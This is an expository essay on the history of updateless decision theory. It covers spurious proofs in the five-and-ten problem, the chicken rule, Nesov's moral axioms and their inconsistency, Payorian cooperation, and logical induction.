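Action 1 is worth 5 and anything else is worth 10. In Slepnev's first version, the world program passes a fixed proof P to the agent:

```
def U():
    return 5 if A(P) == 1 else 10

def A(proof):
    if proof is valid and its conclusion, for some a and u, is
       "A(P) = a implies U() = u, and A(P) ≠ a implies U() ≤ u":
        return action a
    choose an action by other means
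```

The statement in quotation marks gives the utility of action a and an upper bound on the utility of every other action. This appears to be just what an agent should want to know before it takes a.

No proof can meet the condition in this version, because a proof contains the statement it proves, usually as its last line. That statement mentions P, so P would have to contain a complete copy of itself plus the rest of the statement, which would make it longer than itself.

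The second version replaces the text of the proof with a program, Q, that generates it. A statement about "whatever Q returns" only has to include Q's code, which can be short even if the proof is enormous.

```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10

def A(proof):
    if proof is valid and its conclusion, for some a and u, is
       "A(Q()) = a implies U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a implies U() ≤ u":
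        return action a
    choose an action by other means

def Q():
    for each proof P in T, one after another:
        if P proves X:
            return P
```

X is the statement "A(Q()) = 1 implies U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 implies U() ≤ 5". X and Q's code can refer to each other through quining, a standard technique in which a program rebuilds its source code from a template inside it.

### Why the supplier finds its proof

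X is provable by Löb's theorem, as the misleading statement in the five-and-ten problem was, so Q's search ends. This may be surprising, since X looks false at first sight because U's code returns 10 for any action other than 1. Unlike in the five-and-ten problem, Q searches for the proof and A only checks it.

Suppose that X is provable. Q tries every proof and stops only at a proof of X, so it finds one. A checks the proof, finds it valid and returns 1, and U returns 5. Then the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because its "if" part is false. This reasoning follows from the source code and can be formalized in T, so T proves "Prf(X) implies X" and, by Löb's theorem, X. Q therefore does find a proof, and A takes action 1.

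This argument is simpler than the earlier ones because the length of the proofs and the order of the search don't matter. Q has no time limit and ignores every theorem except X.

One commenter at first thought the result meant that the proof system proves falsehoods, then noticed that A makes the second half of X true just by returning 1. The agent still loses 5 units of utility, at least if its "other means" would have led it to the better action.

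The search is very slow, since the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Slepnev had first tried to write a Q that would construct the proof directly, but failed. A commenter called gRR sketched such a program, but nobody in the discussion worked out the details. The argument above relies on Q trying every proof, so it would not apply unchanged to gRR's program.

### Truthful without being neutral

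Slepnev concluded that a proof searcher or mathematical intuition module can be unsafe for an updateless agent even if it returns only valid arguments. Here, an inference system is truthful if every statement it supplies is true, and neutral if the agent's action does not depend on which true statements it supplies or in what order. A's check establishes that the supplier is truthful, but not whether it is neutral.

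The table compares Slepnev's supplier with two others that have the same design but look for a different statement. In each row, "A" means the agent's action when it uses that row's supplier.

| The supplier looks for a proof that | Result |
|---|---|
| A = 1 implies U = 5, and A ≠ 1 implies U ≤ 5 | A takes action 1 and gets 5 |
| A = 2 implies U = 10, and A ≠ 2 implies U ≤ 10 | A takes action 2 and gets 10 |
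| A = 1 implies U = 1,000, and A ≠ 1 implies U ≤ 1,000 | If T is sound, the search never ends |

The last supplier fails because its statement would be false if A acted on it: A would take action 1 and get 5. An adversary must therefore be accurate about the action it wants the agent to take, and can mislead only about the others. orthonormal made the same observation about agents that do their own searching. The adversary can still choose among many actions, because the argument for X would work equally well for the worst of a hundred, as long as T can prove what that action yields.

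The statement in the second row is also a theorem when Slepnev's Q is the supplier, because U's code never returns more than 10. So T proves two true statements, one that seems to favour action 1 and one that seems to favour action 2, but Q passes on only the first.

Nesov described this selectiveness as "motivated skepticism". Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the natural arguments. Because the agent acts on whatever Q finds, that is enough to make the spurious argument's conclusion true. He joked that this took the danger of AI systems that only answer questions to a new level.

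When a salesman mentions only a car's good points, the buyer can still find its faults by inspecting it. But if A inspects X more closely, it only confirms that X is true, because A's own response to the proof makes it true. If A ignored every proof it received and always took action 2, X would be false and Q would never find a proof of it. The proof of X therefore depends on A's decision rule, while the proof that action 2 yields 10 depends only on U.

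The order in which a program searches for proofs can determine what it does, even when no utilities are involved. Slepnev describes an example in *AI cooperation in practice*. The program searches all proofs up to some maximum length for one showing that the program itself returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and it returns 0 if all three searches fail. Slepnev argues that it returns 1. By the same reasoning, a program that began with 3 would return 3, if the maximum length is large enough.

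An adversary is not essential either, since a designer who has the module try short proofs first can cause the same failure by accident.

### Can the world itself mislead the agent?

In Slepnev's example, the fault lies in the supplier. orthonormal asked whether a world program could do similar damage to an agent with an ordinary search, which checks proofs in order of length and acts on the first that appears to show that some action is best, but Slepnev didn't know.

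gRR made several attempts to write such a world. In one, the misleading statement turned out to be no more provable for this agent than for any other, which gRR recognised as missing the point. In the last, A searches for proofs in PA. U searches, up to a very large limit, for a proof that A returns 1, using PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. If U finds one, it returns 5 for action 1 and 0 for anything else. If it doesn't, it returns 10 for action 2 and 0 for anything else. gRR gave an eleven-step argument that A returns 1 and so gets 5.

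*Decision Theories* credits gRR with proving that a malicious game can mislead an agent whose own inference module is good. But Slepnev had questioned the second of the proof's eleven steps, and gRR did not answer. That step starts from the claim that action 1 yields some utility u and any other action yields less. It infers that no statement of the kind A looks for can favour a different action. Slepnev pointed out that if A returns 2 and U returns 0, the claim is true with u = 1, because its part about action 1 is vacuous. But "A() = 2 implies U() = 0, and A() ≠ 2 implies U() ≤ 0" is also true, and it favours action 2.

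His doubt seems to defeat the argument as written. Some true statement of this kind favours action 2 whatever the programs return. If A returns 2, the statement can give the utility A actually gets, and if A returns 1, it can give any number at least as high as A's actual utility. The step treats material implication as a claim about what would happen, which is also how a spurious proof misleads an agent.

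Even a corrected proof would show less than Slepnev's example. The payoffs in gRR's world depend on what a formal system can prove about the agent, so the problem is not fair in the sense used for modal UDT. Once U has found its proof, action 1 really is the better choice because it yields 5 rather than 0.

### Should the agent reject such proofs?

Some readers blamed the agent for accepting the proof. One commenter on *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* objected that A is not an updateless agent. UDT chooses the best of several alternatives, but A's test does not compare them, because whichever action A takes can count as best once the others are ruled out.

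This is a fair criticism of the test, and Slepnev called the agent only "UDT-ish". But his earlier agents also rely on material implication, and they do well because of how they search and choose among the theorems. The objection is that the agent needs real counterfactuals, but it doesn't include a way for the agent to recognise one.

Forbidding the agent to deduce its own action at any point would be simple, but orthonormal rejected this because a proof can refer to the agent indirectly. Arithmetic can encode statements about a program in infinitely many ways, and no program can recognise every encoding of statements about itself. In the tournament, an entrant could instead deduce only how its opponent responds to each move, and read its own payoff from a table. orthonormal could not see how to exploit such an entrant in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. But the entrant would have to trust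 the table without deriving it, and a spurious conclusion about the other player could still make it two-box in Newcomb's problem or defect against a copy of itself.

Dmytry, another commenter, suggested withholding the agent's source code from it and treating its output as an unknown variable. Slepnev replied that A has to know its own code to recognise that a proof is about A. Dmytry answered that problems like Newcomb's already contain the word "you", and that a program could search its input for descriptions of itself and replace each one with the variable. This would stop Slepnev's supplier, which needs to reason about A's code, but the program would have to find disguised copies of itself, which is the hard part of the original problem.

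The agent could also treat the supplied proof as one candidate, search for other theorems itself, and take the action with the highest utility in any of them. In Slepnev's world it would soon find that action 2 yields 10. X would then be false, and Q would find no proof of it. This works whenever the agent can find the better theorem by itself, but an agent that could always do so would not need a supplier.

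### Adding the chicken rule

A commenter on *Decision Theories* first proposed a weaker safeguard, under which the agent would take an action as soon as it had proved that this action yields at least some amount and that every other action yields at most that amount. The commenter then saw that this fails in the test case, a Prisoner's Dilemma against a defector in which defecting pays $1 and cooperating pays nothing. The agent can quickly prove that cooperating yields at least $0, so if it next finds a spurious proof that defecting yields −$1, it cooperates. The commenter then suggested the chicken rule.

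The chicken rule does stop Slepnev's supplier. According to X, U is at most 5 if A does not take action 1, but U's code returns 10 in that case. A few more lines therefore turn a proof of X into a proof that A takes action 1, and so does not take action 2. An agent with the rule would then take action 2, and T would have proved a falsehood. So if T is sound, it does not prove X.

The agent doesn't need an oracle in this example. When A receives a proof, it can search all proofs up to a slightly greater length for one that rules out an action, and take that action if it finds one. T then only has to be consistent, as with the earlier version of the rule for ordinary computers. But Q would now search forever, and since U waits for Q, the world program would never return a utility. Q would need a time limit before the agent could collect its 10.

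This reply succeeds by changing the decision rule, which supports Slepnev's conclusion that checking for validity is not enough. Benson-Tilsen's theorem about playing chicken suggests that such a change is hard to avoid, though the theorem covers only agents that keep one proven utility for each action. Nesov's own response, in *consequentialist formal systems*, was to have the formal system prove a new symbol and have the action respond to it.

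The chicken rule does not always protect an agent from misleading proofs. orthonormal also asked whether a world could exploit an agent with a halting oracle by making only a misleading conditional provable. The variant of the five-and-ten problem in which the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent comes close to such a world, since an agent with the chicken rule still takes the $5.

### Small random deviations

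Dmytry also proposed assuming that the agent always has a small probability of doing something other than what it decided. No proof could then rule out an action completely, so no conditional about an action could be vacuously true.

Slepnev saw two difficulties. The first is that "A() = a" is no longer a purely mathematical statement once chance affects the action. He thought the agent could get around this by comparing expected utilities given each action instead of looking for implications. This works in the world with the supplier, which runs the agent once. Even if the agent almost always takes action 1, the rare runs in which it takes action 2 yield 10, so action 2 has the higher expected utility.

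The second, more serious difficulty is that copies of the agent may deviate separately. Slepnev had raised the same problem about the oracle agent. Suppose a random variable V makes the agent deviate 1% of the time. In Newcomb's problem, the run used for the prediction and the run that makes the choice may share a single V, or each may have its own.

| | Expected utility given one-boxing | Expected utility given two-boxing |
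|---|---|---|
| Shared V | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Separate Vs, agent normally two-boxes | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| Separate Vs, agent normally one-boxes | 990,000 | 991,000 |

With separate deviations, an agent that knows what it normally does finds that two-boxing is better by 1,000 in either case, as a causal decision theorist would.

With a shared V, the agent one-boxes. But the world program's writer must then connect the same V to every run of the agent, and Slepnev objected that this amounts to telling the agent where its copies are. The proof-searching agents were supposed to discover that for themselves. If the deviations are separate, the agent still has to work out how its normal output affects the prediction, which is the logical question it started with.

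Dmytry replied that an inability to handle slight randomness is a flaw in a theory, since every physical agent has some randomness, and it is uncorrelated between agents. Slepnev answered that his algorithms work fine in random worlds, because the program's output is still a logical fact that correlates with many physical facts. He objected only to relying on randomness to eliminate spurious proofs. Dmytry's point about physical agents counts against the proposal, because if real deviations are uncorrelated, they are the kind that leads the agent to take both boxes.

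## Nesov's formal system that makes the decision itself

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* showed in March 2012 that whoever supplies an agent with valid proofs can sometimes control what it does. In May, Nesov proposed a way around this in *Consequentialist Formal Systems*, a post he described as half-baked. He argued that if an inference system can override the decision rule, perhaps the decision should be made inside the inference system, and the agent should only carry it out. The system would no longer be neutral, because its axioms would refer to the agent's utility.

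### Moral axioms

A formal system T could decide only which theorems it has. Its axioms already determine them, but Nesov did not see this as an obstacle, since a deterministic agent's code also determines its action. We can ask what would follow if T proved a statement φ, and design T to prove φ when those consequences are good.

Nesov called his new axioms moral axioms, after the moral arguments in his *Controlling Constant Programs*. For every statement φ and every number u, T has the axiom

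[(Prf(φ) ⇒ U = u) and U ≤ u] ⇒ φ,

where ⇒ is material implication. In words, if the existence of a proof of φ implies that utility is u, and utility cannot be higher than u, then φ is true. Prf here means provability in the whole of T, including the moral axioms.

The part in square brackets resembles "(A = a ⇒ U = u) and U ≤ u", which Nesov thought updateless agents try to prove. An agent that finds a proof takes action a. Here Nesov replaced "A = a" with "Prf(φ)" and moved the step from the argument to its conclusion out of the agent's code and into T.

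### How B becomes a theorem

Suppose that action 1 is worth 10 and action 2 is worth 5, and that T can prove this from the source code. Nesov adds a new symbol B to T's language. B is a statement with no meaning of its own, and it affects nothing except the agent, which follows two rules:

- Prf(B) ⇒ A = 1
- Prf(not-B) ⇒ A = 2

As a program, A goes through T's proofs, returns 1 if it finds a proof of B, and returns 2 if it finds a proof of not-B. It does not compare utilities at all. Since these rules are part of A's code, and U runs A, Nesov assumes that T can use them as facts about the world. The decision then takes four steps:

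1. If T proves B, then A returns 1, and U is 10. So T proves "Prf(B) ⇒ U = 10".
2. T also proves U ≤ 10, because neither action yields more.
3. These are the two conditions in the moral axiom for B with u = 10, so T proves B.
4. A finds the proof of B and takes action 1.

With the payoffs swapped, the same steps would apply to not-B, and A would take action 2.

One commenter worried that Löb's theorem would make the agent take action 1 regardless of its value, as it does for a program that returns 1 whenever T proves that it will. Nesov answered that the agent responds to proofs of B, not to proofs about its action. Löb's theorem does not apply because "Prf(B) ⇒ A = 1" is not an instance of "Prf(φ) ⇒ φ". The commenter accepted this and noted that T could now prove what the agent does without causing trouble. The 2011 agent, in contrast, needs the chicken rule to keep T from ruling out any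 action.

### Decision theory without a designated agent

The designs so far, including *ambient decision theory*, are agent-centred, but Nesov's schema refers only to U and not to A. It applies to every statement φ, and if a proof of φ would lead to the best outcome, it doesn't matter which programs respond to the proof or how many.

A single theorem can therefore direct several agents. Suppose that two machines in separate rooms can each be on or off, and that U is 10 if the first is on and the second is off, and 0 otherwise. The first machine turns on if T proves B₁, and the second turns off if T proves not-B₂. A proof of "B₁ and not-B₂" would turn the first machine on and the second off, making U 10. The moral axiom for that combined statement makes it a theorem, and each machine can then derive its own half. The machines need not share any code, and Nesov allowed each to use its own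 inference system.

T takes the place of preferences for an agent that follows such a system, since T specifies what the agent should do in each situation. But somebody has to connect the agents to the right symbols. The designer has already done this in the example with the machines, but one reader asked whether two similar players in a Prisoner's Dilemma would work out that their actions depended on the same undefined symbol.

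### Why the axioms are inconsistent

A commenter whom Nesov credits as Stuart soon found that the moral axioms contradict one another. Suppose the two actions yield 10 and 5, and let C be the contradiction 0 = 1.

1. The moral axiom for C with u = 10 is "[(Prf(C) ⇒ U = 10) and U ≤ 10] ⇒ C". Since T proves U ≤ 10, this shortens to "(Prf(C) ⇒ U = 10) ⇒ C".
2. T refutes C, so it also refutes "Prf(C) ⇒ U = 10", which means that it proves both Prf(C) and U ≠ 10.
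3. Every statement follows from a contradiction. Having proved Prf(C), T can therefore prove Prf(φ) for every φ.
4. Once T has proved Prf(φ), the moral axiom for φ reduces to "U = u ⇒ φ". T proves that U is either 5 or 10, and φ follows in both cases. So T proves every statement.

The commenter presented the first three steps as a sign that "something weird may be going on", and then added the fourth. The fourth step works whenever T can show that U has only finitely many possible values. Even without that step, T would prove that a contradiction is provable, so T could not be both consistent and sound. Nesov accepted the argument and added a warning to his post.

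A shorter argument gives the same result. If U = u, then "Prf(φ) ⇒ U = u" is true because its consequent is true, and U ≤ u is also true. So every moral axiom implies "U = u ⇒ φ", whether or not φ is provable. For φ = C, this gives U ≠ u. Since u can be any number, T proves that U is neither 10 nor 5, and also that it is one of them.

Nesov had already identified this weakness in the agents he wanted to replace. When such an agent takes a bad action, taking it makes the argument for it true. In the moral axioms, the same weakness makes any utility an argument for every statement.

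### Three repairs

Stuart suggested replacing each axiom with a rule of inference that lets T add φ as a theorem once it has proved "Prf(φ) ⇒ U = u" and "U ≤ u". The refutation began by using an axiom backwards, from "not φ", and a rule of inference cannot be used that way. He was "not confident at all" that this would work, but expected a contradiction to require something like Löb's theorem.

In Nesov's example it requires much less. If T proved 0 = 1, it would also prove B, so A would return 1 and U would be 10. "Prf(0 = 1) ⇒ U = 10" is therefore a theorem, and the rule gives 0 = 1. The shortest proof of B may well be shorter than the proof of this contradiction, so an agent that acts on the first proof it finds might still do the right thing. But its choice would depend on the order of its search, as with several of the earlier proof-searching agents.

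Another commenter thought that the problem called for relevance logic, a family of logics in which the premises of a valid argument must bear on its conclusion. This would block both refutations, because in relevance logic "P ⇒ Q" does not follow merely from Q being true or from P being false, and a contradiction does not imply every statement. The commenter gave a different reason, that relevance logics allow an implication to be used in only one direction. That doesn't seem right, since the standard ones let us infer "not Q implies not P" from "P implies Q".

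Nesov preferred to keep the usual rules of inference. Anyone who adopted relevance logic would have to rebuild the arithmetic of provability in it, then show that the moral axioms are consistent and still lead to good decisions. Nobody in the discussion tried this. Another reader also distrusted material implication, because it has almost nothing to do with dependence, and suggested writing causal diagrams into the logic instead. But then someone would have to draw the diagram, which the search for proofs was meant to make unnecessary.

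The third suggestion was to allow moral axioms only for symbols with no other content, like B. Before testing this, we need to fix a problem with the agent's two rules. If T proves both "Prf(B) ⇒ A = 1" and "Prf(not-B) ⇒ A = 2", it also proves that B and not-B are not both provable, because A cannot return two values. T then in effect proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent even without moral axioms. To avoid this, we can have A return 1 if T proves B and 2 otherwise, but A then needs an oracle to determine whether T proves B.

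The restriction removes the contradiction, because if we read B as true, every moral axiom for B is true, since B is its "then" part. But the axioms for B still imply "U = 5 ⇒ B" and "U = 10 ⇒ B", so B is a theorem regardless of which action is better. If action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10, A still takes action 1. Adding moral axioms for not-B would make T inconsistent again, because they imply "U = 5 ⇒ not-B" and "U = 10 ⇒ not-B".

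Suppose we also allow only u = 10, the highest possible utility. The one remaining axiom is

(Prf(B) ⇒ U = 10) ⇒ B.

If T consists of PA and this axiom, it proves B exactly when PA alone proves "Prf(B) ⇒ U = 10". One direction is immediate from the axiom. For the other, take a proof of B in T and replace the symbol B with 0 = 1 wherever T uses it, leaving the coded statements inside Prf unchanged. The result is a proof in PA that "Prf(B) ⇒ U = 10" cannot be false. Since A returns 1 exactly when T proves B, we get

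A = 1 if and only if PA proves "A = 1 ⇒ U = 10".

This agent chooses correctly no matter which action yields 10. It is also the agent in Fallenstein's small example of modal UDT. So one version of Nesov's idea survives, but only as an agent that people can describe without moral axioms. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* studies a sentence of the same form, which is true if and only if it provably implies a second sentence. The first sentence represents the action and the second represents the outcome.

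### Faults that Nesov listed

Nesov had found other problems before anyone pointed out the inconsistency. The schema can only produce decisions that T can prove to be perfect, so U needs an upper bound that some decision reaches. If the best action yields 10 but T can prove only that U ≤ 12, the intended argument fails because T cannot prove that 10 is the maximum or that any action yields 12.

The axioms also trigger one another. Once T has proved B, it can prove that U = 10, which meets the conditions of the moral axiom for every other statement. Nesov thought at first that this might be tolerable, since nothing matters after T has secured the best utility. He still hoped for a less perfectionist system that would improve things gradually without ever becoming inconsistent.

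In Dai's game with two copies, the moral axioms lead to a contradiction before any decision is made. The copy that sees i goes left if T proves Bᵢ, and right if T proves not-Bᵢ. A proof of either "B₁ and not-B₂" or "B₂ and not-B₁" would send the copies different ways and earn the best payoff. The moral axioms therefore recommend both statements, which contradict each other. UDT1.1 breaks the same tie by picking one of the two best mappings. A formal system can't do this, because all its theorems hold at once.

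It is also unclear what T would prove in such a case. If T cannot determine what its theorems would lead the copies to do, it cannot show that either statement leads to the best payoff, so neither moral axiom applies. Nesov wondered whether T would then prove some cleverer statement that leads the copies to the right actions. He thought the schema should probably cover only theorems of some special kind, and compare the consequences of proving one with those of proving specific others.

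### Supposing a proof instead of an action

Nesov's moral arguments have the form "Prf(A = a) ⇒ U = u" instead of the earlier "A = a ⇒ U = u". At the end of the post, he suggested that this technical change might be worth more than the "philosophical bells and whistles" around it.

The five-and-ten problem shows how this blocks the usual route to a spurious proof. If T proves that A takes the $5, it has refuted "A = 10", and "A = 10 ⇒ U = 0" follows. But "Prf(A = 10) ⇒ U = 0" does not follow in the same way. T would first have to refute "Prf(A = 10)", that is, prove that "A = 10" is unprovable, which it can't do if it is consistent.

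A narrower version of the problem remains. If T proves that A takes the $5, it also proves U = 5, and then "Prf(A = 10) ⇒ U = 5" is a theorem because T has proved its "then" part. The $10 bill no longer appears worthless, but it appears to be worth no more than the $5 bill. The sensible statement "Prf(A = 10) ⇒ U = 10" is also hard to prove in T, because the obvious argument needs "Prf(A = 10) ⇒ A = 10", which T can prove only if it proves A = 10. Nesov's symbol B avoided this difficulty because the agent's code connects a proof of B to an action.

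Even with such symbols, supposing a proof can be worse than supposing an action. In one example, the agent has three actions worth 5, 10 and 0. It returns 1 if T proves B₁, otherwise 2 if T proves B₂, and otherwise 3. T consists of PA and one moral axiom for each symbol, both with u = 10. To recommend action 2, T must prove "Prf(B₂) ⇒ U = 10". But if T were inconsistent, it would also prove B₁, and A would return 1, giving U = 5. T cannot rule this out, so it does not prove B₂. It does not prove B₁ either, so the agent takes action 3 and gets 0. Modal UDT, which supposes "A = 2" instead, takes action 2.

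Nobody appears to have developed Nesov's schema further, but others have since used the same kind of supposition. The closest later work concerns programs that play a Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. Andrew Critch, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), used a lemma by James Payor to show that groups of such programs can cooperate. The lemma reads:

*If T proves "Prf(Prf(x) ⇒ x) ⇒ x", then T proves x.*

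Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls the group trustworthy if verified cooperation implies actual cooperation, which is the statement "Prf(x) ⇒ x". The lemma then covers a group whose members all cooperate once they have verified that the group is trustworthy. Its proof is short:

1. If x is true, then "Prf(x) ⇒ x" is true. So if T proves x, T also proves "Prf(x) ⇒ x".
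2. By the assumption, x then follows. This establishes "Prf(x) ⇒ x" as a theorem.
3. T can verify that this is a theorem, so the assumption gives x.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* applies the idea to two players. Its program cooperates if T proves that a proof of its own cooperation implies that the opponent cooperates. This is close to Nesov's form of argument, with the opponent's cooperation in place of a utility. The argument suits this problem better than the five-and-ten problem, because the opponent responds to what it can prove about the program. However, according to the post, "implies" is still material implication, so the condition also holds for an opponent that always cooperates.

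According to *Is there only one FairBot?*, the new condition is equivalent to the rule of an older program, FairBot, which cooperates if T proves that the opponent cooperates. If T proves that the opponent cooperates, the conditional follows immediately. Conversely, if T proves the conditional, the program cooperates. T can prove that it does, and that this is provable, which establishes the "if" part of the conditional. T therefore proves that the opponent cooperates.

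Nesov wanted to compare the consequences of one theorem with those of another, and the discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* includes an attempt to do so. The proposed program cooperates if its opponent would cooperate given a proof that the program cooperates and would defect given a proof that the program defects. It should therefore cooperate with FairBot, but the post's author could not prove that it does. FairBot defects only when it finds no proof of cooperation, so showing that it would defect requires assuming that T is consistent. That assumption must also hold inside the supposition where the program considers what FairBot would do, not just in the real world. The author called this problem apparently fatal to the proposal.

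Payor used a related idea in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), on programs that choose their successors. A program should accept chocolate when offered it, and should accept only successors that will keep doing so. If it requires a proof that every later program in the chain accepts chocolate, Löb's theorem prevents it from accepting even a copy of itself. Payor's weaker standard counts a program as good if it accepts chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good in the same sense. The program can then prove that its copy is good, because the copy accepts only successors that it has proved good. Payor described the method as brittle, because it depends on adding a reference to provability just before the next program searches for a proof.

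## Probabilities over logical statements as the module

Dai's agent was supposed to work even where it had no proofs, because its mathematical intuition module supplies P_y, a probability distribution over how the world programs run if A returns y. The natural way to build the module has two stages. The first is to find a single function P that gives sensible probabilities to logical statements nobody has yet proved or refuted. The second is to obtain P_y by conditioning P on the statement "A returns y". Researchers have made much progress on the first stage.

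### Counting logical worlds

In 2012 a contributor to LessWrong described an updateless agent with a fully specified probability function P. Let S be the set of all sentences of PA shorter than some enormous length. A "logical world" labels every sentence in S true or false. The agent works through a far longer list of PA's theorems and discards each world that one of them shows to be contradictory. It gives the remaining worlds equal probability, so P(φ) is the fraction of them in which φ is true.

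For example, let S contain only the sentences a, b and "a or b". There are eight ways to label them true or false, and four of these conflict with the meaning of "or". Of the other four, a is true in two and "a or b" is true in three, so their probabilities are 1/2 and 3/4. Adding the theorem "b implies a" rules out one more labeling and raises P(a) to 2/3.

The agent uses P much as UDT1.1 would:

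1. It lists every policy.
2. If P gives probability 0 to "A follows policy f", it follows f at once. This is the chicken rule again.
3. Otherwise, for each policy f and each world program, it computes the probability of each utility given that A follows f. It weights the results by the probabilities of the world programs and adds them up.
4. It follows the policy with the highest total.

Step 2 never triggers. PA's theorems are true, so the world with all the correct labels always survives. If step 2 made the agent follow f, "A follows f" would be true in that world, so its probability could not have been 0. Every policy therefore has a positive probability, and the division in step 3 is always possible.

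This depends on the list being too short to determine what A does. With a long enough list, every policy but one would have probability 0. The agent stays uncertain about its own policy only because its own run is longer than anything on the list.

When PA quickly proves what a policy leads to, that result holds in every surviving world and the agent gets the right answer. Otherwise the agent can go wrong, because equal weights make sentences independent unless a theorem connects them. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging has code too complicated to analyse, but has correctly predicted a thousand other programs. That record would barely change the agent's probabilities for the next prediction, so the agent would see no link between its own output and the predictor's, and would keep its $100.

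The designer was unsure that this P was useful, and offered it mainly as something definite to prove theorems about. One odd bias is that P makes a statement more probable the more ways there are to label the other sentences when it is true, which has little to do with evidence. Nobody in the discussion knew whether the probabilities would converge as the length limit grew, or how much they depended on the way PA's sentences are written.

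One reader suggested instead adding a random statement y to PA and defining the probability of x as the chance that x is consistent with PA + y, given that PA + y is consistent. This gives theorems probability 1 and refutable statements probability 0. But most short statements have no bearing on a given undecidable x, so they leave both x and "not x" consistent. Both would get a probability near 1, so these numbers aren't probabilities in the usual sense.

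### Priors that favour short sentences

Workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, took up the problem in 2013. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, wrote up work with Paul Christiano and others that starts from a mathematician whose finite memory holds only a limited set of sentences and their negations. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* describes how Christiano's method then assigns probabilities to these sentences. The method starts from a "pre-prior" that is larger for shorter sentences, and picks the closest assignment that meets a set of consistency conditions. A computer can check these conditions quickly between pairs of sentences. One condition, for example, is that φ and "not not φ" get the same probability.

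Abram Demski proposed another prior in 2012. It draws sentences at random, short ones more often, and keeps each one that doesn't contradict those already kept. The probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in the resulting theory. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a later variant by Demski, Benja Fallenstein and the post's author, which samples programs instead of sentences.

Demski's prior is coherent, which means that it respects every logical relation between sentences and gives probability 1 to every theorem. A program can approximate it ever more closely. An agent A that reasons about itself can't use the exact prior, even though coherence is usually desirable. A halts, so PA proves what A returns, and a coherent P gives that output probability 1 and every other output 0. The agent has to use the approximations instead, and coherence in the limit guarantees almost nothing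 about them. A reasoner could give probability 1 to both "this program returns 0" and "this program returns 1" until it finished running the program, and still be coherent in the limit.

### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) adapts an old argument about betting to set a standard for beliefs held before the reasoning is finished. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability on the grounds that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that together lose money for certain. Avoiding every such set is too strict a requirement for beliefs about logical statements, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem that you don't can always offer you one. *Logical Induction* requires only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can win an unlimited amount from you.

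Their definition has four ingredients, for a formal system T:

- A *deductive process* releases theorems of T over time. On day n it might have released every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.
- A *market* sets a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ on every day n. The price is for a share that pays $1 if φ is true, and it doubles as the reasoner's probability for φ.
- A *trader* is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell. Its running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n ("polynomial time"). The amounts it trades must vary continuously with the prices.
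- A *plausible world* on day n is a labelling of sentences as true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems released so far.

We value a trader's holdings by what they would be worth in each plausible world. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

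Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the deductive process releases the theorem, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world. From then on the trader gains 50 cents a day and can never lose more than it spent before the release, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from statements that T neither proves nor disproves. Suppose φ and ψ are two such statements, but "φ or ψ" is a theorem. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. After the theorem appears, at least one of the two statements is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10.

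The continuity condition deals with self-reference. Let χ be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader whose trades could change abruptly with the price could buy χ below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, profiting at any price. If its trades have to vary continuously with the price, there is some price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither.

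Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an ordinary program can produce such a market. The program lists all polynomial-time traders and makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, and so on. It combines the copies into one trader, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). Each day it looks for prices at which the combined trader gains at most a tiny amount in any world. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the trades are continuous. If any single trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, which these prices prevent.

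### What follows from the criterion

The proofs of the main results all describe a trader that would get rich if the result were false. For instance, the price of each sentence must converge, because if it kept swinging, a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices P_∞ are coherent. They are 1 for theorems of T, 0 for statements T refutes, and strictly between 0 and 1 for statements T leaves undecided.

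The results about finite days set logical inductors apart. If a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For large n, the market therefore assigns the nth theorem a probability near 1 by day n, perhaps long before a proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start believing the rest.

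If a sequence of statements shows no pattern that the market's traders could detect, the prices approach the frequency of true statements. Equal weights on logical worlds could not provide this kind of learning. For digits of pi at positions too remote to compute, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10%. If a predictor is right about 99% of a sequence of programs and its errors look random to every such trader, the price of "the next prediction is right" approaches 99%.

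The market also learns relations between statements it can't decide. If a slow program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input, the prices of the three possible outputs for the nth input come to add up to about 1 by day n.

A logical inductor can assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own prices. Suppose χ_n is true exactly when the market prices χ_n below a fixed number p on day n. The price then approaches p so closely that no trader can reliably predict which side of p it will fall on. The market's prices also approach 1 for statements that a search of a given computable length will find no contradiction in T. But if T is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, and the price of "T is consistent" converges to a limit below 1.

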